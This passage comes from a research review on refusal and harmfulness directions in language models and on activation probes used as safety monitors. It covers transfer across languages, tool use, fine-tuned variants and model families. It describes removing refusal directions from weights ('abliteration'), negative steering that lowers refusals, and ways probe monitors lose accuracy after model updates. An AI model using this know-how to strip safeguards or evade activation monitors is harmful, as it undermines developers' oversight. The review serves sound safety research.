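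When a reader objected that saying "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by directly promoting the words models use to refuse. They also found that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. This is the opposite of what we might expect from the 55 probes, and it strengthens the doubts about the shared baseline.

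Refusal directions can still differ between situations. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared two directions in Gemma-2-9B. One separated harmful requests from ordinary questions, and the other separated questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", from the same ordinary questions. The cosine between them was 0.25, but the exact value may not be reliable because Khindkar and Povarova fitted each direction on only 10 prompts per class. The difference also seems to be partly about style. When they added a difference of means for harmful requests while the model was refusing questions about itself, the model usually still refused, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens.

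### Why one study finds 0.1 and another 0.8

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) report results that seem to contradict the separation of harm and refusal. In five models from different families, they computed one direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests, and another by comparing refused with accepted harmful requests. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.69 to 0.86.

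The likely explanation is that they computed both directions at the point where the model begins its reply. According to Zhao and colleagues, the embedding there mostly reflects refusal. Suppose that recognising harm adds (1, 0) to an embedding, and deciding to refuse adds (0, 2). If the model refuses 70% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, the harmful mean minus the harmless mean is

(1, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 2) = (1, 1.4)

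Among harmful requests, the mean for refused requests minus the mean for accepted requests is (0, 2). The cosine between these two directions is 0.81, even though harm and refusal are perpendicular in this example. Harm and refusal can therefore have separate representations even when the cosine at this position is high.

By the same arithmetic, different refusal rates alone can make two models' directions differ, which is a problem for transfer. Suppose two models represent harm and refusal identically, but one refuses 90% of harmful requests and the other 20%. The usual recipe gives (1, 1.8) in the first model and (1, 0.4) in the second, which have a cosine similarity of 0.78. Taking the embedding at the end of the user's instruction should reduce this effect, because the refusal component is weaker there.

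### Fourteen languages

Translation is a useful test because it changes the words of a request but keeps most of the meaning. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. They computed refusal directions in models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. They then applied a direction from one language, unchanged, while the same model processed another language, which is direct reuse across languages but not across models.

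Researchers can test whether refusal depends on a direction by suppressing that direction and counting the refusals that remain. Using this test, Wang and colleagues found that refusal in every language they tested depended on the English direction. Suppressing directions from German, Chinese or Thai removed nearly as many refusals in all three models used for that comparison.

Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B gave the matching result, reducing its compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages. The main exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%. Without the added direction, the model refused fewer than half of the harmful requests in Yoruba and more than 90% in every other language.

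Directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which explains why one could replace another. But models refused less often in some languages. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models separating harmful from harmless prompts less well in those languages, which they measured with the silhouette score. The score is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and around 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German.

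This explanation is incomplete, because the silhouette score alone doesn't predict whether the model will refuse. Yoruba's score in the same model was 0.32, higher than German's, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba prompts form compact groups that still aren't well separated.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

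Yoruba was the only language in that set with very little training data, so *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment with three other such languages. Qwen2.5-14B complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

Ivanova measured transfer as the share of existing refusals that depended on a direction. This corrects for some models having few refusals to lose. The table gives this share for each pair of languages, calculated from Ivanova's compliance rates.

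| Direction from | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 94% | 13% | 56% |
| Bashkir | 1% | 25% | below 0 | below 0 |
| Tajik | 30% | 63% | 6% | 0% |

A negative figure means refusals became more common. The English direction worked in all four languages, while the Bashkir direction hardly worked in any. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusal in any language. That conclusion seems too strong for Tajik, whose direction accounted for 63% of refusals in Belarusian.

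The figures for Bashkir and Tajik as targets are also uncertain. The model refused only about 46 of the 572 harmful requests in Tajik and 69 in Bashkir, so a few replies can change the percentages noticeably. Adding the English direction gave clearer results, cutting compliance from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

The cosine similarity between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01 at the layer where Ivanova computed them. The two were more similar at later layers, while for Tajik the best match was at earlier layers. Using the same layer for every language may therefore understate how similar their directions are, just as using the same layer for every model could. Translation errors may also contribute to the low similarity, since Ivanova used machine translation and checked it without being natively fluent in any of the three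 languages.

The effect of language may also differ between model families. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) measured how closely features for detecting harm are tied to features for identifying the language. In late layers, this link was strongest in a Llama and a Qwen model but nearly disappeared in a Gemma model.

### Harm recognised but not refused

A model that answers harmful requests in a less common language may fail to detect the harm, or may detect it and still answer. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found evidence for the second explanation in Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

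One study used 100 pairs of prompts, each with a malicious request and a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. For each language, it computed a harm direction from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. Partway through the network, the directions for the five Indian languages had cosine similarities of about 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. Because the prompts in each pair were closely matched, this agreement is less likely to come from topic or style.

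They then compared generations in which the model refused with ones in which it complied, using the hidden state at the point where the model gives its verdict. The average difference between the two groups was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. This difference also grew much larger in the last layers, whereas harm was easiest to detect in the middle ones.

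The two are still causally connected. Adding the harm direction a single time had an effect that faded within about two layers. Adding it at every step of generation turned 65% of the harmful requests that the model had previously answered into refusals, along with 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same length changed about 13% of the harmful requests. Adding the refusal direction did not reliably cause refusals, although Kompella and Mahajan tried this on only five cases.

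Another measurement may explain why refusal varies by language. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small subnetworks. In each layer, Kompella and Mahajan found the ten subnetworks whose use was most closely related to harm. English and the Indian languages shared many of these in the middle layers, but by the last layer the overlap was no greater than chance. The overlap rose and fell in the same way in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

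The harm signal was stronger in English, where the difference of means was 37 units long, than in the Indian languages, where it was 22 to 25. A detector with one threshold for all languages could therefore miss more harm outside English, even though the directions nearly match. Kompella and Mahajan describe the near-perpendicular geometry as specific to the model, so other models may connect recognition and refusal more directly.

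### From refusing in words to acting with tools

An AI agent can do harm by calling a tool, such as a function that transfers money, without writing anything harmful. Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law to test whether refusal in chat carries over to such actions. Each request appeared once as ordinary chat, once with tools available, and once with tools and extra pressure on the model. They used fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it left out a required authorisation.

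One study computed a direction in each of five models from harmful and harmless chat requests, then applied it to tool-use versions of the requests. A text's projection onto this direction is called its refusal activation. Low refusal activation predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after chat refusal | AUROC | Unsafe calls prevented | Cosine of chat and tool directions |
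|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 0.81 | 24% | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 0.76 | 20% | 0.77 |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 0.77 | 34% | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 0.79 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 0.86 | 13% | 0.21 |

The third column shows the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when tools were available without extra pressure. The fifth shows what happened when Gupta and colleagues reset the refusal activation to its value for the matching chat prompt. When this prevented an unsafe call, the model usually made no call instead. In every model, at least 80% of the remaining calls were unsafe, so the direction affects whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

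Llama's refusal activation was about the same with and without tools, so resetting it changed little. The 13% figure is therefore not good evidence that the direction has no causal role. In the other four models, the activation fell when tools were available.

Other tests also gave different results across model families. Refusal in chat depended partly on the direction in Command-R, Mistral and Llama, but not in Qwen or Gemma. When Gupta and colleagues added the direction at its natural strength, refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 33% in Qwen and from 1% to 24% in Llama, but stayed at 0% or 1% in Mistral and Gemma. Command-R also refused more often, but half its output was broken text.

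Some of this variation may come from the choice of layer. Each direction came from the layer with the longest difference of means, which was always more than 80% of the way through the network. Only Command-R's direction passed a standard check that suppressing it leaves harmless replies largely unchanged. A layer chosen for its effect on behaviour might have produced more consistent results. Even so, the comparison shows that a direction can predict behaviour about equally well in five model families while affecting it very differently in each.

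### Which component is more widely shared

There is somewhat better evidence that harm recognition is shared than that refusal is. In Sarvam-30B, harm recognition was similar across six languages, while refusals were uneven. Zhao and colleagues found that harm recognition largely survived fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions. Refusal depends more on what a developer trained the model to do and on whether that training covered the language or situation.

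The evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions worked across most of the 14 languages they tested in several model families, a broader test than the one on Sarvam-30B. These directions also varied less between kinds of harm. But they were computed from harmful and harmless prompts, so part of what transferred may have been harm recognition.

A harmfulness direction taken at the end of the user's instruction and computed from many kinds of harm is probably the better starting point for a detector meant to work in several models. But none of these studies took such a direction from one model and tested it in another, so the agreement they found between languages and situations is only indirect evidence that it would transfer.

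## Scoring fine-tuned versions of the same model

Directly reusing a safety direction is most likely to work between models fine-tuned from the same original, where it could also save work. Developers publish many variants of popular open-weight models, some of which refuse far less than the original, and testing each one means generating and judging hundreds of replies. *RAS* proposes the Refusal Alignment Score as a quicker first check, which uses directions from the original chat model to score its variants.

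### How the Refusal Alignment Score works

The reference model for each family (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B) is the developer's official chat model. The procedure, SafeVec, uses 11 ordinary requests, 11 harmful ones and 11 jailbreak prompts, which wrap the harmful requests in framing such as role play. Every embedding comes from the last token of the prompt.

1. At each layer of the reference, compute the difference of means, harmful minus ordinary.
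2. Choose a run of consecutive layers where the reference separates the two kinds of request well. The researchers did this by inspection, and picked layers 22–30 for Llama, 27–29 for Gemma and 22–26 for Qwen.
3. Run the harmful and jailbreak prompts through a variant. Take the cosine between each embedding and the reference's direction for that layer, then average over layers and prompts. The mean of the harmful and jailbreak averages is the variant's raw score, s.
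4. Subtract s from the reference's raw score to get the drop, d, and divide by b, the typical drop for a very unsafe variant. To find b, the researchers measured the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests a model complies with) of five to seven calibration variants per family. They set b to the median drop among those with a rate of at least 80%.
5. Multiply by γ, which adjusts for how quickly attack success rises with the drop in that family, and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 100:

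RAS = 100 / (1 + exp(5(γd/b − 0.75)))

For a worked example, the researchers weakened the Llama reference in stages by repeatedly removing part of its refusal directions from the weights. The original scores 0.283 on harmful prompts and 0.193 on jailbreaks, so its raw score is 0.238. After eight rounds the two values are −0.090 and −0.143, which average −0.116, and the drop is 0.354. For Llama, b is 0.378 and γ is 0.971, so γd/b is 0.910 and

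RAS = 100 / (1 + exp(5 × 0.160)) = 31

This model scored 31 but complied with 82% of harmful requests, so the score isn't the percentage of harmful requests it refuses. The reference always scores 97.7 because its drop is zero by definition, even though the Llama reference complied with 11% of harmful requests and the Gemma reference with 23%.

### Results on 18 variants

The researchers then scored six more variants in each family and compared the scores with 100 minus the attack success rate in per cent, using a separate set of harmful requests. The Pearson correlation in the table measures how well the points fit a straight line, and the Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. Brackets give 95% intervals.

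| Family | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.926 (0.46 to 0.99) | 0.943 (0.52 to 1.00) | 14 of 15 |
| Gemma | 0.994 (0.94 to 1.00) | 0.771 (0.00 to 1.00) | 12 of 15 |
| Qwen | 0.952 (0.62 to 0.99) | 0.943 (0.52 to 1.00) | 14 of 15 |
| All 18 | 0.934 (0.83 to 0.98) | 0.851 (0.64 to 0.94) | 127 of 153 (83.0%) |

The overall association is strong, but six models per family are too few to determine how well the score ranks variants within a family. For Gemma, the interval for the rank correlation reaches zero.

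The test was also easier than it looks. Judging by their names, at least six of the 18 variants are "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning someone deliberately weakened their refusals. Abliteration usually removes a refusal direction, so a score based on such a direction should detect it. One Qwen variant also has the same name as a calibration model, so it may not have been held out.

The choice of prompts seems to matter little, at least for the Llama reference. The researchers built directions from five different sets of prompts, and the cosine between them averaged 0.939, ranging from 0.888 to 0.974. The reference's raw score averaged 0.298 when extraction and scoring used the same prompts, and 0.287 when they used different ones. That gap is small compared with Llama's b of 0.378. The researchers did not check whether the ranking of the variants stayed the same.

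Scoring five variants took between a third and an eightieth of the time needed to generate and judge replies, not counting the time to measure the attack success rates used for calibration. If an auditor had to measure those first, the paper's timings imply that the method would save time only from the seventh variant for Gemma and Qwen, and from the eleventh for Llama.

### Two variants that don't fit

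One of the calibration variants, Llama-3.1-8B-Lexi-Uncensored-V2, complied with 93.9% of harmful requests. Its alignment on harmful prompts was still positive at 0.064, close to the 0.074 of a variant that complied with only 28%. The formula gives it a score of about 68, compared with about 35 for another uncensored Llama variant that complied with 63% of requests, so the score ranks these two in the wrong order by a wide margin.

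The opposite happened with a Gemma variant trained on reasoning examples. Its alignment on harmful prompts was lower than the reference's (−0.026 compared with 0.037), but it complied with fewer harmful requests (7.6% compared with 23.0%). The formula gives it a score of about 86, while a Gemma variant for writing documents gets about 96 even though it complied with 34% of harmful requests.

The paper doesn't establish why these variants are exceptions. The direction probably reflects both recognising harm and refusing, and the Lexi variant may still recognise harmful requests that it no longer refuses. The Gemma variant may have learned to refuse in a way that the reference's direction doesn't capture.

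Some evidence suggests that training can change a model's refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests, with largely the same prompts. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three models, training on written-out safety reasoning produced the most distinct direction.

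### Why each family needs its own version

The directions have to be extracted again for each model family because the families don't share coordinates. The best layers and the scale also differ. The reference models' raw scores are 0.238 for Llama, 0.242 for Qwen and 0.009 for Gemma. A raw score near zero is therefore normal for Gemma's official chat model, but among the Llama models, the Lexi variant has such a score. The value of b ranges from 0.141 for Gemma to 0.378 for Llama.

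The results therefore support extracting the direction anew in each of three families and reusing it directly within that family. They provide little evidence about whether safety directions are universal, because no vector from one family was applied to another. The scores put variants from different families in the right order 81% of the time, compared with 89% within a family, but the cross-family comparisons depend on calibration against measured behaviour.

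### Steering a model with its relative's direction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InferAligner*, had earlier reused a direction directly to steer fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B separately on finance, medicine and mathematics, and the three resulting models complied with 32 to 38% of harmful requests. They then took a direction from Llama-2-7B-chat, the safety-trained version of the same base model, and added it to each fine-tuned model's hidden states whenever a request appeared harmful. Compliance fell to zero in all three models, and to at most 0.2% for jailbreak prompts. Accuracy on the finance, medicine and mathematics tests did not change.

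A direction extracted from the fine-tuned model itself determined which requests were classified as harmful. Adding this direction to the model did not make it reliably safe, but adding the chat model's direction did. The fine-tuned models could apparently recognise harmful requests but needed the chat model's direction to refuse them.

The detector probably accounts for much of the near-perfect results. The harmful test requests and the examples used to extract the directions both came from AdvBench, and the finance, medicine and mathematics questions look nothing like those requests. The paper says that a fixed refusal message triggered by the same detector would have a similar effect. The method also worked with Qwen pairs and InternLM pairs, but the two models in a pair always shared a base model.

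A refusal direction transfers much less well the other way, from a base model to its chat version. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, added refusal directions to Llama-3.1-8B's chat model while it responded to harmless requests. The model refused all of them when its own direction was added, but only 8% with the base model's direction. Truthfulness directions worked about equally well whichever model they came from. A likely reason is that a base model already represents truth, while most refusal behaviour comes from later training.

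A direction for harmful character may also form late. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors for several character traits, taken from early versions of the base model Apertus-8B, could steer the finished chat model. But the vectors for "evil" had almost no effect when taken before the model had processed 13 trillion tokens.

### How far fine-tuning moves a direction

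Fine-tuning a finished chat model can also move its refusal direction. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models on reasoning problems and general dialogue for ten passes through the data. The refusal direction moved most during the first pass and kept drifting afterwards, with large changes in the deep layers. Penalising changes in the hidden states along the original direction made the models safer, which suggests that the drift contributes to the loss of refusals.

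Some components change less. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) found that fine-tuning barely changed how safe and unsafe replies were distributed at one attention head of Llama-3-8B, the head most useful for the paper's steering method.

A direction can rotate quite far and still work as a detector. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a probe for unsafe requests on each of four base models, then applied it unchanged to the developer's chat version and to a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The difference-of-means direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the reused probes had AUROCs of 0.872 to 0.942, which were 0.006 to 0.033 below those of probes trained on those versions.

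The rotation of the direction explains much of the change in AUROC. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, rotating the direction by an angle θ multiplies their separation along it by cos θ, which is 0.82 for 35 degrees. For the reasoning version of Llama, that would lower the AUROC from 0.930 to about 0.886. The reused probe reached 0.897, perhaps because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe and so did not affect its scores. Directions for unrelated properties, such as prompt length, rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

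The position of the embedding can matter more than the amount of fine-tuning. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on ordinary data (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*). In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

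At the last token of the user's request, the probes kept 97 to 113% of their original class separation in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, they kept a median of 87% in the versions that maintained their refusals and 38% in those that refused less. In the versions that refused less, the difference between the two positions was smaller on requests from new sources, where the probes kept 84% at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the prompt.

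Across the 138 versions, those whose compliance rose more tended to keep less separation at the end of the prompt (rank correlation −0.87). This supports the idea behind the Refusal Alignment Score, which also uses the end of the prompt. None of these versions had been abliterated, so this is a fairer test than the one on the 18 variants. The results also confirm that the score must be calibrated separately for each original model. Versions of Qwen3-32B kept 57 to 76% of the separation after compliance rose by 11 to 20 points, while five versions of Gemma-3-12B kept only 42 to 50% after rises of at most 8 points. For detecting harmful requests, the end of the request again worked better.

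In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found more damage in a Gemma and a Qwen model. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lowered a reused probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, did so in at most 3%. Across all updates, drops this large were more common for probes that detected private information (57%) or harmful requests (36%) than for probes trained to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them (8%).

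Duan's results may differ from those of Cao and colleagues partly because Duan used only the end of the prompt. Duan's harmful requests were also harder to detect, with a median AUROC of 0.946 before the update. A loss of separation lowers AUROC much more when the classes already overlap. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, halving a separation of 6 standard deviations lowers the AUROC from almost 1 to 0.98, while halving a separation of 2.3 lowers it from 0.95 to 0.79.

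Even when the AUROC hardly changes, an update can shift the scores enough that the old threshold no longer works. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless requests and then applied them to updated models in 18 tests. The share flagged at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no AUROC changed by more than 0.006. In the nine tests of the first phase, resetting the threshold on stored harmless requests restored the intended rate without new labels.

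If the ranking has deteriorated too, a map fitted on unlabelled text can bring the new model's embeddings back towards the old coordinates. Duan tried this on 111 damaged probes and counted all of them as repaired, but the criterion was that the map recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that such maps can leave the threshold badly placed. The share of harmless requests flagged was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with a general linear map, and in 13 of the 27 with a rotation.

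## Probing unrelated model families with a shared direction

Models from different developers share neither starting weights nor coordinates, so a probe usually fails if it is moved from one to another unchanged. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) applied probes from Llama-3.1-8B directly to Mistral-7B and vice versa. The probes performed at chance, even though the two models have the same width and number of layers. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), harm probes for Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 each had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on familiar data, but the absolute cosine similarity between any two of them was at most 0.02.

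Probes for harmful requests trained on one model often work well in other model families once researchers translate between the models' embeddings. Probes for properties of a model's own behaviour work less well, and results are also weaker for some models and methods.

### Anchor coordinates

To translate between models, Kim and Han describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of reference prompts, or anchors. They use 300 anchors, 20 from each of 15 public benchmarks. For a behaviour such as refusal, the method has five steps.

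1. In each model, compute the anchors' embeddings at one layer, using the last token. Subtract their mean μ from each and scale the results to length 1. Call these vectors â₁, …, â₃₀₀ and stack them as the rows of a matrix Â.
2. Describe a text with embedding h by its cosines with the anchors, r(h) = Â(h − μ)/|h − μ|. This list has 300 entries in every model, whatever the model's width.
3. In each source model, compute the difference of means d between positive and negative examples, scale it to length 1, and convert it to anchor coordinates, u = Âd.
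4. Average u over the source models to get c.
5. In the unseen model, use that model's own anchors to turn c back into a direction, v = Âᵀc = c₁â₁ + c₂â₂ + … + c₃₀₀â₃₀₀.

The direction v is a weighted sum of the unseen model's anchor vectors. An anchor gets a large positive weight if it lies far along the behaviour's direction in the source models. The unseen model has to process the anchors but needs no labelled examples.

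Kim and Han used the averaged direction v only for steering. For detection, they trained logistic regression probes on the source models' anchor coordinates and applied them to the unseen model's coordinates. Their AUROCs therefore measure how well the trained probes transfer and do not test v.

### Four families that agree, and Gemma

The table gives the average cosine between models' directions in anchor coordinates, and the AUROC when each model in turn is unseen. "The four" are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, and the Gemma model is Gemma-2-9B. The second column shows whether the positive and negative examples came from the same dataset.

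| Behaviour | Datasets | Cosine among the four | Cosine with Gemma | AUROC, the four | AUROC, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Same | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | Same | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Sentiment | Same | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Emotion | Same | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Gender bias | Same | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Racial bias | Same | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
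| Toxicity | Different | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics | Different | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Science | Different | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Factual questions | Different | 0.83 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Average | | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The "refusal" examples are harmful and harmless requests, and the labels don't depend on whether any model refused them, so the refusal probe detects harmful requests. On two datasets not used for training, its average AUROC for the four models was 0.81 on JailbreakBench and 0.96 on XSTest, compared with 0.68 and 0.78 for Gemma. Kim and Han attribute part of the drop on JailbreakBench to harmless prompts that are close to harmful, such as a request for a story whose hero uses heroin.

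The cosine similarity between models' directions is a poor guide to how well a probe transfers. Gemma's direction for factual questions points slightly away from the others, but the probe trained on the other models still had an AUROC of 0.83 on Gemma.

The method needs little data. With Mistral as the unseen model, the average AUROC was 0.952 with 75 anchors and 0.956 with 300. A single source model performed nearly as well as four, averaging 0.938.

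### How well the detection results hold up

Kim and Han used labels from the unseen model to choose its layer, although the method is supposed to need none. For each model, they chose the layer whose directions had the highest cosine with those of the other families. Calculating that cosine requires the model's own direction, which comes from labelled examples.

This choice of layers seems to have made little difference to detection. When Kim and Han used the same relative depth in every model, the average AUROC over all five families was 0.907 at five-eighths of the way through, within 0.003 of the result with the chosen layers. At the other depths from halfway onwards, it was 0.893 to 0.902. However, the cosine of 0.79 is probably somewhat too high, because it is an average of the quantity they maximised. They did not repeat the steering experiment at other depths.

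The mix of datasets matters more. The toxic examples are online comments and the non-toxic ones are news stories, so a probe can separate them by genre. The mathematics, science and factual examples have the same problem. Probes average 0.99 on these four behaviours for the four families, and 0.92 on the six whose examples come from matched sources. For Gemma, the averages are 0.82 and 0.68.

Leaving Gemma out also raises the average from 0.90 to 0.95, the figure in Kim and Han's abstract. They report results with and without Gemma, but they define the group of four remaining models by its high cosines. A developer with a new model would not know in advance whether it belonged in that group.

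Finally, 80 of the 300 anchors came from safety benchmarks, including 20 from XSTest. No anchor duplicates a test prompt, and the method doesn't use anchor labels, but XSTest was still not an entirely new source. The anchors also gave the coordinates plenty of contrast between harmful and ordinary requests, which may be important. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used 600 neutral sentences as anchors and got an AUROC of only 0.76 on XSTest across 18 pairs of models, although their models, training data and layers also differed from Kim and Han's.

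### What back-projection does to a direction

Step 5 doesn't undo step 3. Suppose we use one model as both the source and the target. Its direction d becomes Âd in anchor coordinates, and going back gives

v = ÂᵀÂd

This round trip multiplies d by the anchors' Gram matrix, G = ÂᵀÂ, instead of returning d unchanged. G scales each axis in proportion to how much the anchors vary along it, so v tilts towards high-variance directions and loses any part of d along which the anchors do not vary.

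For example, suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the anchors vary nine times as much along the first as along the second:

G = [270 0; 0 30]

The diagonal entries add up to 300 because there are 300 anchors of length 1. The direction (1, 3), which lies mostly along the second coordinate, becomes (270, 90). This is the same direction as (3, 1), which lies mostly along the first coordinate, and its cosine with (1, 3) is 0.6.

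The same distortion occurs between models. If the target's embeddings are an exact rotation R of the source's, the method should return Rd, but it returns RGd. Averaging over several source models does not remove the distortion.

A related problem is that converting directions to anchor coordinates can raise the cosine between them. In the example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. After conversion, their dot product is 270 − 30 = 240 and each has a squared length of 300, so their cosine is 0.8, about the same as Kim and Han's average of 0.79 for the four families. Their plots do show directions for the same behaviour clustering together, so the agreement is partly specific to each behaviour. To interpret the 0.79, we would also need the average cosine between directions for different behaviours.

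One remedy is to whiten the embeddings, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. The similarity between a text and an anchor a becomes

(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. If another model's embeddings are Wh + b for an invertible W, its covariance matrix is WΣWᵀ, so W and b cancel and the similarity is identical in both models. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* combined this with anchors optimised to cover the data well. A sentiment classifier trained on an English model's coordinates then had an F1 score of 92 on a French model, compared with 69 for ordinary cosines and random anchors.

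For probes on large language models, whitening can do more harm than good. Alpman and Altun found that a rotation fitted on whitened embeddings matched the neutral sentences better than an ordinary rotation, but its average AUROC over four tasks was 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary rotation. Whitening enlarges the low-variance directions, which are the hardest to estimate and which tended to line up less well than high-variance directions in all their pairs of models. The bias in back-projection may therefore sometimes help by suppressing parts of a direction that would not have transferred, but it would hurt if the information about safety were in a low-variance direction.

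### Steering Mistral with the averaged direction

Kim and Han tested the averaged direction by steering Mistral with a vector built from the other four models. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge the replies, and counted every reply it labelled safe as a refusal. The table shows the percentage of replies counted as refusals.

| Dataset | No steering | Averaged direction, −5 | Averaged direction, +5 | Mistral's own, +5 | Random, +5 |
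|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 81 | 64 | 86 | 89 | 82 |
| JailbreakBench | 33 | 22 | 65 | 54 | 47 |
| XSTest | 86 | 54 | 100 | 94 | 88 |

The abstract reports that refusals rose by as much as 0.46, which is the difference on XSTest between steering at −5 and at +5. Compared with no steering, refusals on XSTest rose by 14 points. The largest rise from the unsteered rate was 32 points, on JailbreakBench, but a random direction of the same length also raised refusals there by 14 points.

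The averaged direction clearly affects Mistral's replies, and at +5 it did better than Mistral's own direction on the two datasets not used to compute either direction. But Llama Guard can label a confused, harmless reply as safe, so the rates do not show how often Mistral declined. Steering at this strength can cause such confusion, and at +5 the mathematics direction cut Mistral's accuracy on maths problems from 64% to 3%.

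### A preliminary search for one unsafe axis

*Do Language Models Share Unsafe Directions in Activation Space?*, a research note posted in 2026 under the name moe-zbeeb, looked for a single axis shared by several models. It is preliminary and gives few details, but it includes the most striking failure of transfer between families.

The study computed an unsafe direction in each of seven models from 300 unsafe and 300 safe prompts, averaging the hidden states of the last five tokens. It then used ridge regression (linear regression that penalises large weights), fitted on 3,000 ordinary instructions, to map the directions into a reference model. Pythia-1B was the reference for three small models and Llama-3-8B for four larger ones. In each group, singular value decomposition gave the axis that best fitted the mapped directions.

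The average cosine between the mapped directions and their shared axis was 0.72. This overstates how similar the directions are, because each axis was fitted to the same directions it was compared with. Even four mutually perpendicular directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with their average. If four directions each have a cosine of 0.72 with their average, the average cosine between pairs of them is only 0.36.

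| Model | AUROC, own direction | AUROC, shared axis |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.711 | 0.698 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.660 | 0.738 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.797 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.861 | 0.797 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.866 | 0.819 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.851 | 0.235 |

The shared axis did better than the model's own direction in the two models whose own directions were weakest, perhaps because combining several directions averages out some of their noise. It did worse in the other five. None of the seven models was unseen, since each contributed a labelled direction to the axis.

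### How a high cosine can go with a reversed ranking

In Llama-2-13B, the shared axis ranked most of the safe prompts as less safe than the unsafe ones, even though the note reports a high cosine for this model too. The note suggests that Llama 2's different safety training is responsible but doesn't test this.

A positive cosine does guarantee something. If u is the shared axis and m_unsafe and m_safe are the class means of the mapped embeddings, the gap between the average scores is

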